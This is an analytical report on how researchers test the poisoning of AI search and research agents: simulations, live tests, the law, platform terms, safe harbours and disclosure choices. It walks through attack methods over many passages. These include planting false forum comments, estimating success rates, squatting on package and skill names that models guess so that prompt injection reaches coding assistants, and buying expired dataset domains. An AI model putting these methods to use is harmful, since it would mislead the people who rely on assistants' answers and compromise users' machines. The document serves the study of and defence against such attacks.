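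Retriever interposition includes a real search, so the attack can fail at that step. To generate the text for each subject in the WARP tests, Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the test questions and held back the rest, since a real attacker wouldn't know every question. However, interposition works only with agents whose searches the researchers can intercept.

Researchers can test a closed product if they control the files it reads. They could open a business account for an invented shop, upload a false lead-test report for a jug, and ask the commercial assistant about the jug. ConfusedPilot did something similar with Microsoft's Copilot. But in a test account with 50 documents, the false one competes with far fewer others than it would in a real company's archive. The account also has to be separate from the researchers' own workplace, or a colleague might rely on the false document.

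Researchers can measure the opportunity for an attack alone by recording the openings in a live service without using them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted how often OpenAI's and Google's research agents cited pages that anyone can edit. Their count comes from the real products, but it provides less evidence about the model's behaviour than a replay does, because neither agent received a false text.

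Harmless markers, such as Liu and colleagues' Cactus Gravity Protocol, test the whole route from publication to answer. A claim about lead might face stricter filters and more competition from honest pages, so it might not reach the answer even if a harmless marker does.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by running the test with the provider. The provider could add the false comment to the search results for the researchers' requests alone, which would be retriever interposition on the commercial product. The test still couldn't show whether the forum's moderators would have deleted the comment. The provider would also control access to the system, so readers would need to know who chose the questions and whether the researchers were free to publish a result unfavorable to the provider.

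Researchers can also use one method for the public part of an attack and another for the harmful part. Two studies did this for attacks other than RAG poisoning.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether an attacker could get false data into the datasets that developers use to train models. Earlier research had mostly assumed this was possible and studied the effects.

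One of these collections, LAION-400M, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, with captions. Anyone training a model on it downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domains have since expired, so a stranger can buy one and supply different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images would cost at most $60 a year.

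This would be useless to an attacker if nobody still downloaded the images, so the researchers checked by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recording the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders received no altered images. Each domain's front page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody got in touch.

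Search-engine crawlers and other visitors also sent requests, so the researchers counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset images they controlled, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests to those domains also had to be for those images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

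The researchers tested the harmful part on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image as the attacker wanted.

Together, the two parts show that people were downloading from addresses an attacker could buy, and that altered images could affect a model. They don't show that 800 models would have been poisoned, because some downloaders may never have trained a model and others may have filtered the images first.

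The second half of the study concerned Wikipedia. Many training sets use snapshots of the site, and those of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article.

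They also needed to know how long false edits last. They said that making some and timing their removal would be the most accurate method, but considered it unethical. Instead, they examined 18 months of public edit history, identified reversals from the editors' comments and measured how long each had taken. A successful edit has to come before the snapshot and survive until it. From the snapshot and reversal timings, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They added that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

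Zou and colleagues cite this estimate in support of PoisonedRAG. It is relevant to a database built from a Wikipedia snapshot, but much less relevant to an assistant that reads the live site, where a false edit might last only a few minutes. The timings also cover only edits that someone reversed, so they don't measure how long a subtle falsehood lasts if nobody notices it.

### Harmless packages in public, harmful ones in private

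Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied HalluSquatting, an attack that exploits names AI models invent. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to download a hypothetical software project called Riverkit. To find it on the code-hosting site GitHub, the assistant also needs the name of the account that owns the project, and the model may guess that this is Riverkit too. If nobody has registered that account name, an attacker can register it and publish a project containing instructions to the assistant. The attack is therefore a form of indirect prompt injection rather than an attempt to plant a false claim.

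The researchers measured the guesses without publishing anything. They asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025, but 0.9% of the time for five older ones.

To test whether assistants would download from a wrongly guessed account, the researchers registered one such name and put a copy of the genuine software there. In sets of 20 trials, six coding assistants downloaded the copy between 7 and 20 times. The researchers then added harmful instructions to the downloaded files on their own test machine and recorded whether the assistants followed them. One version of the assistant Cursor downloaded the software in 7 of 20 trials and followed the harmful instructions in 5 of those 7, an overall success rate of 25%. Across the assistants, the overall rate ranged from 20% to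 65%.

They used the same design for skills, the add-ons for OpenClaw and similar assistants. On ClawHub, a public marketplace, they published copies of genuine skills under names that assistants were likely to guess. With one model, OpenClaw chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials covering 14 skills. The researchers kept the skill with harmful code on their own machine.

Strangers could have downloaded the public copies, but the copies worked like the originals. An ethics board approved the plan beforehand. The researchers hid the GitHub project when they weren't running experiments, and removed everything at the end.

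However, the paper is inconsistent about its main safeguard. The sections on ethics and limitations describe only harmless public content, but the account of the GitHub experiment says the researchers "briefly populated" the registered project with harmful instructions. If they did so while the project was public, other people's assistants could have downloaded those instructions. A dated record of everything they published would resolve the inconsistency.

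The experiment also can't show whether a harmful version would get past a platform's malware checks, because a harmless copy gives them nothing to detect. ClawHub told the researchers that its automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. Spira and colleagues cite other research that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub and ways around such scanners. This shows that the checks sometimes fail, but not how often they would have stopped this attack.

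### How much a missing step could matter

The WARP simulation also skipped a step. On the live web, a comment has to stay online and enter the search index (S), a search has to return it to the agent (E), and the report has to mention the product (M). As with the laboratory attacks, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the overall success rate:

Pr(S) × Pr(E | S) × Pr(M | S and E)

The vertical bar means "given that". Zhang and colleagues measured only the last two terms. When they targeted one page per subject, Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented product in 50.6% of those, so the overall rate was

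0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%

The simulation in effect set Pr(S) at 1. If only half of such comments survived and entered the index, the overall rate would be about 15%, and if a tenth did, about 3%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the survival rate, so these figures are only illustrative.

Even 3% would be about 30 false recommendations in every 1,000 reports. An attacker can also post more than once. If each of ten comments had an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That would bring the overall rate back to about 20%, even if extra surviving comments added nothing. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because a moderator who recognised one comment might delete the rest and ban the account.

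The three terms can also affect one another. A bland comment may survive longer but be less likely to change the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text may last longer on a lightly moderated forum, but searches may return that forum less often. Multiplying a survival rate from one community by WARP's exposure rate from another could therefore be misleading.

Even if a comment is indexed, its text may not reach the assistant. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues put the planted sentence in the page's search snippet. A real search engine selects the snippet's text and might leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. Their test with full threads avoids this problem because the agent received the whole discussion. With three target pages per subject, Co-STORM received the poisoned text in 35.7% of runs and named the product in 18.8% of all runs. That test still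 assumed the comment would stay online.

Researchers could estimate the survival rate without posting anything, as Carlini and colleagues did with Wikipedia. They could record how long other people's existing promotional comments last. They would miss comments that looked completely genuine, which may survive longest.

### What the press made of the result

Zhang and colleagues attacked only the three open agents, but some press coverage in June 2026 did not clearly distinguish those agents from commercial products.

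404 Media claimed in its headline that manipulating "AI Search" was "trivially easy". The article's first sentence named ChatGPT and Google's AI search as tools powered by the kind of agent that planted text could manipulate. The article explained that the researchers had posted nothing on Reddit but didn't name the three agents they had attacked. Earlier that month, 404 Media had named both products in a headline about companies posting spam, so a reader could easily have combined the two stories.

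Antipov (2026) went further in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"), whose summary claims that algorithms trust ordinary users' text more than reliable sources. The experiment didn't test the headline's claim or the summary's, because it didn't use ChatGPT or compare how much the agents trusted different kinds of source.

Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* has a similarly broad headline, but the article names the three agents and says the result is "not proof that any specific consumer chatbot has been fooled in the wild". It is less careful about OpenAI's agent, which it says apparently filters out user-generated content "aggressively". Zhang and colleagues write that the low citation count could also come from what the agent retrieves or how it selects sources to cite.

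Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* kept the main qualifications. It stated that the 38% to 51% success rate applied only when an agent retrieved the altered page, and it explained why the researchers had not attacked the commercial agents.

The researchers contributed to the confusion. Their title, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, doesn't specify which agents they tested. One of them, Harold Triedman, told 404 Media that the attack "really is just that simple", though he also mentioned the need to evade moderators. On an Indicator podcast, he gave success rates of 20% to 40%, close to the overall rates for one poisoned page, and a cost of two cents per run. Two cents is cheap for rehearsing an attack, but the figure seems to leave out the work of keeping comments online.

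Spira and colleagues' title has a similar problem because it refers to a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls, and the researchers never built one. They showed that an assistant could run harmful code on their own test machine and argued that an attacker could repeat this on many others.

### What "feasible" allows a researcher to claim

Zhang and colleagues call their work a "feasibility demonstration of agent manipulation attacks in realistic conditions". For the open agents, this description is fair if "realistic" refers to the live searches and editable pages, but too strong if it means that they tested every step.

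A researcher can call an attack feasible after showing that the tested steps work and giving a good reason to think that an attacker could complete the others. For WARP, the untested step is getting a promotional comment to stay on a public site, which marketers already manage at least some of the time. This supports the claim that someone could poison Co-STORM's reports through an editable page, but not that 31% of real attempts would succeed.

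The claim also has to name the system. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research often cites editable pages, which justifies their calling it "potentially vulnerable". Elsewhere they write that the citations suggest it is vulnerable to WARP. This stronger claim depends on how Gemini would treat the planted text, which they could not test.

Showing that an attack is feasible doesn't show that it has happened or is likely, because people may have no reason to carry out even a cheap and effective attack. Carlini and colleagues showed that their expired-domain attack was practical, then searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used it and found none.

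A failed demonstration doesn't show that poisoning is infeasible. If a false comment about the Marlow 2 doesn't change an assistant's answer, the researchers can report only that this comment failed on that system under those conditions. A different page or wording might succeed.

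## What do the law and platform terms permit?

A researcher who plants a false comment about the Marlow 2 on a forum is subject to three sets of rules. The forum decides what its members may post, the search engine decides which pages it will show, and the assistant's provider decides how people may use the assistant. Permission from one does not bind the others. For instance, OpenAI could approve a test of ChatGPT but could not allow researchers to deceive the members of somebody else's forum.

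The consequences of breaking a rule also depend on the kind of rule. The state can prosecute a crime, while a company can sue for breach of contract, although it generally has to prove a loss to win substantial damages. A company can also suspend an account without going to court. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but the figure doesn't show how many belonged to researchers.

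### The assistant's provider

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either term. Asking ChatGPT which water filter to buy is ordinary use, but asking it 100 times to see whether a planted comment has changed the answer is arguably unsolicited safety testing. Another passage allows research, evaluation and benchmarking, but it appears among the rules on training other models, so it may not override the ban. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, so researchers can ask for one, but OpenAI doesn't have to agree.

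Researchers can break platform terms by how they collect answers, even if their questions are allowed. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users from extracting output automatically. Liu and colleagues used browser automation to question assistants, including ChatGPT, and collect the pages they cited. They kept the request rate low and did not bypass the assistants' interfaces. They say their work was consistent with platform terms "to the best of our understanding", but OpenAI's wording has no exception for slow automation.

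Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to manipulate the sources of search engines or AI systems by seeding them with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. The rule covers what people do with Anthropic's products. A researcher who used Claude to write the jug comment and posed as a customer would break it even if the target was ChatGPT, but one who wrote the comment by hand and only asked Claude for advice afterwards might not. Anthropic also bans using its products to circumvent other platforms' terms, so breaking the forum's rules can also break Anthropic's.

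A private test can break these rules too. Anthropic prohibits creating false health information as well as spreading it, and states no exception for unpublished text. It allows security research on systems that researchers own or have permission to test, but that exception appears in the section on breaking into computers and networks. Anthropic also bans prompt injection that bypasses its guardrails, unless it has authorised the test. SIREN's edits that added instructions to a page come closer to breaking this ban than those that added false rankings, although a biased list of restaurants may not count as a harmful output.

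Under its general terms as revised in May 2024, Google, which provides Gemini, similarly treats jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as abuse unless they are part of its own safety and bug-testing programmes. Researchers can avoid all three companies' terms by running an open model on their own computers, though the model's licence still applies.

### The site that hosts the text

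Reddit's sitewide rules require members to post authentic content and follow each community's rules, and prohibit spam and other content manipulation. A report of an invented laboratory test is not authentic content. Members may use pseudonyms but may not impersonate people or organisations deceptively. Communities can add stricter rules, as r/changemyview did for AI-written comments. Reddit also runs a programme that gives researchers access to data, but that access does not include permission to plant posts.

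Wikipedia welcomes research, but its policy that the site "is not a laboratory" forbids projects that harm articles, even temporarily. It also asks researchers to discuss potentially controversial projects with the community first. Under a separate guideline, people should not insert false information to test whether editors will catch it. Carlini and colleagues studied past edits instead of making false ones, so they also avoided breaking these rules.

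### The search engine

Google defines search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Its examples now include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into its AI answers.

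The policy concerns answers in Google Search, so an attempt to influence only ChatGPT would fall outside its wording. But the policy has no exception for research, so even a harmless, clearly labelled test page could count as attempted manipulation if its author wrote it to see whether an AI Overview would repeat it.

The penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the search results, and it affects the site rather than the person who posted. Google lists spammy forum posts as an example and notes that site owners often don't know about them. A researcher who planted many comments could therefore reduce a forum's traffic without being penalised, though a single comment is unlikely to have that effect.

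Google prohibits automated queries, including scraping search results, without express permission. This rule also matters for simulations, because retriever interposition depends on large numbers of live searches. A test that misleads nobody could still break the rule by scraping Google's results.

### When is it a crime in the United States?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Among other things, it forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors used to argue that using a computer for a forbidden purpose exceeded authorised access, which could have made it a federal crime to breach a website's ordinary terms.

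The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they have a bad reason for entering parts that are open to them. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits or whether a contract can too.

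In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academic researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. A federal district judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the Act and dismissed the case as moot. The ruling does not bind other courts, but *Van Buren* supports the same conclusion.

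Under these decisions, someone who registers for a forum and posts a false comment through the normal form has probably not gained unauthorised access. But the Act also covers people who knowingly transmit information or code and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, a provision that *Van Buren* did not interpret. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data. Applying the provision to a forum comment would read it too broadly, because almost any lie posted online could then be a crime. An injected instruction that makes an assistant delete a stranger's files would fit the provision much better.

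Conduct that is legal under the Act can still breach a contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that the company hiQ Labs had probably not broken the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

Returning after a ban is riskier than breaking a posting rule. In Facebook's case against Power Ventures, the same appeals court held in 2016 that breaking a site's terms did not in itself violate the Act, but that continuing to use the site after its owner had expressly withdrawn permission did.

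OpenAI's terms could also expose a researcher's employer to liability. Most disputes go to arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services. An organisation that uses the services must cover third-party claims arising from its use or from a breach of the terms. If a rival jug maker sued OpenAI over a poisoned answer, OpenAI might try to recover the cost from the researchers' university.

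In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge good-faith security research under the Act. CyberScoop presents this policy as a model for later protections in AI. The policy covers testing done solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public. A simulation on the researchers' own computers would easily meet that standard, but a false public claim that a jug removes lead would be hard to justify under it. The policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors, so the department can change it and companies can still sue.

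Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access to their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

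The decision did not make red-teaming illegal, and it left an existing exemption for security research in place. It also has little effect on poisoning research, because editing a private copy of a page or posting a comment does not normally involve breaking a technical lock.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law is less clear about breaches of terms. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to programs or data, even if the person bypasses no security measure. It also forbids unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair the reliability of data on a computer, or who is reckless about whether the act will do so. Whether a post is unauthorised depends partly on what the site's owner has consented to.

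*DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests how a court might approach this. The defendant, a teenager, had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server implicitly consents to receiving emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a forum's owner likewise consents to comments, but not to comments designed to corrupt the forum's data. The argument is weak for one comment that leaves the forum working normally, and stronger for thousands of automated posts.

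In December 2025, the UK's Computer Misuse Act had no specific defence for security researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that month that the government was looking at creating one for people who find and report vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. Without such a defence, researchers have to rely on the owner's permission or on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest.

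In the European Union, criminal law is mostly national, but a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum that national laws can exceed. Member states must criminalise intentional access without right when the person infringes a security measure. The directive's preamble says that a breach of terms of service should not by itself be grounds for criminal liability. Belgium and Portugal have introduced legal protection for researchers who meet conditions such as acting proportionately and reporting what they find.

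European copyright law allows some of the copying that private simulations require. UK law lets people copy works they can lawfully read for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and EU law has a similar exception for research organisations. Contracts, including a forum's terms, cannot override either exception. However, a court might have to decide whether adding a false comment to the copy still counts as analysis. Data-protection law may also apply, because forum threads often contain usernames and personal details.

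Users' contracts also differ by region. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain much the same bans as the American version, but require OpenAI to act "reasonably and objectively" when deciding whether to suspend an account. The law of the user's home country applies, except for commercial or business use, which falls under Californian law.

### Promises to leave researchers alone

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies offer both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account suspensions, since a promise not to sue is little help to researchers who can no longer use the system. They suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet applicants to prevent attackers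 from posing as researchers and to stop companies from choosing only friendly evaluators.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to US policymakers that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called for reporting programmes that cover a broad range of AI flaws and protect the people who report them.

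Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended outputs as well as conventional security. In its general safe-harbour terms, HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. The definition of good-faith research in IBM's own policy (IBM, 2025) closely follows the Justice Department's. OpenAI invites good-faith reports of security flaws through a bug bounty. Many companies offer much less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no established policy even for receiving reports.

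Anthropic's safe harbour for researchers is narrow. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it alone decides who has done so. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and systems that belong to third parties. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules of May 2026 repeat the promise and exclude model responses. Neither document guarantees that researchers can keep their accounts, which was the second protection Longpre and colleagues wanted.

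Researchers can apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for permission to test the company's models, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This may be reasonable while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but it is a poor arrangement for an independent study of poisoning if the company can stop researchers from publishing an embarrassing result.

None of these promises would stop the forum from acting against the person who plants the jug comment.

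### Is breaking terms wrong in itself?

People who accept a site's terms have made a kind of promise, and *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to take contracts seriously. But few users read these terms and none can negotiate them. A company can also write terms that serve its own interests at the public's expense. Prohibiting an experiment in a site's terms is therefore probably not enough to make it unethical.

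One way to judge a term is to ask whether anyone else would have a complaint if the company waived it. If Reddit allowed researchers to post false health claims, its members and the people who read assistants' answers could still be misled, so the experiment would be wrong even without Reddit's rule. If OpenAI waived its ban on unsolicited safety testing, a researcher who asked ChatGPT a few questions about water filters would harm nobody. That makes breaking the ban much easier to justify, particularly if OpenAI has ignored or refused a request for permission.

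*Sandvig* shows how terms of service can obstruct useful scrutiny. The researchers could hardly compare how hiring sites treated different applicants without inventing some. If they had needed permission from each site's operator, the operators with the most to hide could have refused.

Some platform terms protect both users and the company. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said that the researchers had broken its terms and that a Federal Trade Commission order required it to protect users' privacy. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did have a duty to protect personal data, but its explanation was also convenient because its advertising was under investigation.

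Even a self-serving rule may be worth keeping for practical reasons. A provider often can't tell a researcher from an attacker by their account activity, and a rule with an exception for good motives would be hard to enforce. Heavy automated traffic also costs money and can slow the service for others. These are good reasons to test lightly and ask first, but they don't justify banning all independent testing, because an outside body could vet testers to separate researchers from attackers without giving the provider a veto.

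### A private simulation and a planted comment

The table applies these rules to two tests of the false lead claim. The simulation adds the comment to a private copy of a forum thread, and the live test posts it on the forum itself.

| Rules | Private simulation | Planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's provider | None with an open model, apart from its licence; with a commercial one, possible limits on testing, automation and writing false health claims | The same limits, plus Anthropic's ban on seeding sources if Claude helps to write or post the comment deceptively |
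| The forum | Possible limits on copying threads | Bans on inauthentic content and manipulation |
| The search engine | No automated queries without permission | A spam policy whose penalties affect the forum |
| US criminal law | Unlikely to apply if the researchers obtained the material lawfully | Probably not unauthorised access, but a poor fit for the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research |
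| UK criminal law | Unlikely to apply if the researchers obtained the material lawfully | Uncertain, because the forum has not consented to deceptive posts |
| Most likely penalty | A suspended account | A deleted comment and a banned account |

Researchers can remove most of the remaining problems with the simulation by using an open model, getting the threads in a way the forum allows, and paying for search results from a service that has permission to supply them. If they need a commercial model, they can ask the provider in writing whether the test is acceptable and keep the reply.

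The planted comment is harder to bring within the rules, because even if the forum's owner gave permission, Google and each assistant's provider would still apply their own rules. If the comment made a false claim about a real product, a competitor that lost sales might also sue. The rules against fake reviews in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mainly target businesses, so they pose a greater risk to a marketer than to an academic with nothing to sell. An academic whose study was funded by a filter company would have less reason to feel safe.

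## Whom should researchers tell, and how much should they publish?

Suppose the researchers studying the Marlow 2 have finished a private simulation in which a false forum comment got an assistant to claim that the jug removes lead, and they now want to publish. In conventional security research, they would use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the responsible company privately, giving it time to fix the flaw, and publishing after the fix or an agreed deadline. EchoLeak suited this procedure because Microsoft ran the vulnerable assistant and could repair it.

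No single company is responsible for the weakness behind the jug comment. Liu and colleagues describe a gap between the sites, which control what people may publish, and the assistants, which select which published pages to cite. The forum could delete the comment, but it doesn't control how assistants use the comments it keeps. One provider could stop its assistant from reading forums, but other companies' assistants would still read the thread.

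The vulnerability would remain even if every company acted, because assistants can't report what other buyers think without using pages that strangers can edit. Zhang and colleagues call it structural for this reason.

Researchers may also not know which company to tell about a single product. Piao and colleagues point out that many companies build AI applications on another company's model, sometimes without saying so. Researchers who tell only the model's developer could miss the part of the cause that lies in the application. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one attack worked about twice as often on Gemini 3 Flash when the model ran inside OpenClaw.

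Coordinated disclosure still makes sense for the parts of a finding that a company can fix. For example, Doubao kept citing articles after the researchers had deleted them, and its owner could presumably clear out the old copies. Researchers can withhold the details of such a fault until the company has fixed it. Waiting for a general fix for poisoning makes less sense, because there may never be one and moderators would have no warning in the meantime.

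### Will the companies accept the report?

Piao and colleagues, who found no reporting channel at 36% of AI vendors, also studied which reports the others would accept. They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and checked bug-bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website for its rules on reporting flaws. They found 168 documents, some of them little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors mentioned flaws specific to AI. Two of the researchers independently classified 100 sample passages from those vendors' policies and mostly agreed, and one then classified the rest.

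The study has no category for answers manipulated by outsiders, so it can't show how many vendors accept reports of them. The table lists the closest categories and how many times the policies put each in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
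| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

If the planted comment contains instructions to the model, the researchers can report it as prompt injection, which most of these policies accept. A false test result without instructions is harder to classify. "Data poisoning" may not cover it, because the study groups that term with attacks on models and some vendors may mean only training data. "Harmful output" might cover a false claim about lead, and the travel company Priceline's definition includes misleading responses. A vendor might also dismiss the answer as a hallucination, even though the model repeated its source accurately. According to Piao and colleagues, only 5% of vendors accept reports about content problems such as toxicity and misinformation.

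Some of the vendors' reasons for excluding AI problems don't apply to poisoning. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", but a poisoned page affects other people's sessions. Meta excluded problems it could not consistently reproduce. That is a fair reason to reject a report based on one screenshot, but researchers can address it by giving the success rate over many runs.

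OpenAI's reason for excluding model security problems from its bug bounty is harder to answer. It said they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That fairly describes a model's tendency to accept a claim that several pages agree on. A bug bounty may therefore be the wrong channel for reporting it, but the company could still use the information.

Researchers may still be able to report a finding that a company's bug bounty excludes. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, offered a separate channel for AI problems, such as a form or an email address, but did not pay for reports made through it. Some vendors also act on problems that their policies don't mention. Cursor fixed a prompt-injection flaw in its coding assistant, although its disclosure policy did not mention AI.

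These policies date from August 2025 or earlier. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025, so researchers should check the current rules before sending anything. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules of May 2026, for example, exclude model responses. Researchers should also check whether their report would reveal that they broke the company's terms. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing could discourage people from sending it results obtained with ChatGPT.

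### What five studies released

Researchers have made very different choices about what to release and whom to tell. The table compares four poisoning studies with *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a jailbreak study that gives a reason for notifying nobody.

| Study | Released | Withheld | Whom the researchers told |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, by Zhang and colleagues | Simulation code, questions, attack prompts and raw outputs | No exclusions listed | No notice to providers reported |
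| SearchGEO, by Chen and colleagues | Code, questions, scores and edited model outputs | Full attack cases, except on request | No notice to providers reported |
| SIREN, by Caville and colleagues | Method, overall results and one redacted run | Captured pages, business names, full transcripts and attack software | Anthropic |
| Live study, by Liu and colleagues | Method and results | Templates for writing posts, and tools that would make misuse easier | All ten assistants' providers, six of which acknowledged the report |
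| ADVERSA, by Owiredu-Ashley | Code, scores and conversation logs | Attack prompts, except on request | No vendor |

Zhang and colleagues were the most open, although they describe their files as available to reviewers, which may not mean a permanent public release. Their simulator, GEOSTORM, lets other groups test an agent without posting anything online. But the files also include the prompts used in the attack, and the raw outputs probably show which pages the agents retrieved most often. An attacker could target those pages until the search results changed.

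Chen and colleagues share their full attack cases only with people who agree not to deploy them or use them to influence live search results. This keeps the texts away from casual users, but a dishonest applicant could break the agreement. The researchers also withheld a list of telltale signs that they had edited out of the attack texts. Such a list could help developers build filters, but also help attackers evade them.

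SIREN's captured pages belong to other people, and the edited versions make false claims about real businesses, so Caville and colleagues had reasons to withhold them besides the risk of misuse. Withholding the attack software offers less protection, because the paper describes the procedure step by step, so a competent programmer could rebuild the software. It also makes the results harder to check, since other researchers can try the method on new pages but can't repeat the original trials. The paper doesn't report how Anthropic responded.

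Liu and colleagues told the providers which citation patterns an attacker could exploit, and suggested defences such as drawing on a wider range of sites. The providers of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report. The paper lists no acknowledgement for Yuanbao or Grok, the two assistants with the highest citation rates for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, or for Wenxin or DeepSeek.

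The researchers describe no similar report to the sites that hosted their posts. They did ask sites to delete the posts bought from a vendor, but a site wouldn't learn about the wider problem from a deletion request alone. Sites such as Medium and Sohu could look for coordinated posting even if the assistants' providers did nothing.

Owiredu-Ashley told no vendor because the study had identified no new technical vulnerability, only request framings that other researchers had already described. That is a good reason not to delay publication but a weak one for not sending a report, since an email takes little effort and a developer might not know that its latest model still fails in a familiar way.

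Withholding the prompts may also have achieved little. According to Owiredu-Ashley, the released tools include a model trained to write attacks, which someone could use to produce new prompts.

### Do manipulators already know?

Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both defend publication partly on the grounds that people already manipulate AI answers, and there is good evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 companies that sell visibility in AI answers or related marketing. Ten advertised monitoring of those answers, and six advertised posting across several platforms. Their $14 vendor used five sites, four of which the researchers had already identified as often cited by assistants. The vendor may have chosen those four because they are large Chinese platforms rather than because assistants cite them, but either way it didn't need the paper to find them.

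Manipulators differ in how much they already know. A company that publishes thousands of promotional articles may learn little from a paper on poisoning AI assistants' sources, while a supplement seller who has never tried it may learn that it works and how to begin.

Ready-made tools can spread a practice to people who don't understand it. The companies behind the promotional memory links that Microsoft found, for example, got the method from free tools. So the fact that some manipulators already know about poisoning justifies publishing that it works, but not releasing software that finds target pages, writes the comments and posts them.

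Some measurements help both attackers and developers. Zhang and colleagues report how their attack's success changed with the length of the planted text, which an attacker can use to decide how much to write. Developers can learn from the same results that shortening the extracts an agent reads won't be enough to stop the attack, because the agents usually cited even texts of about eight words when a search returned them.

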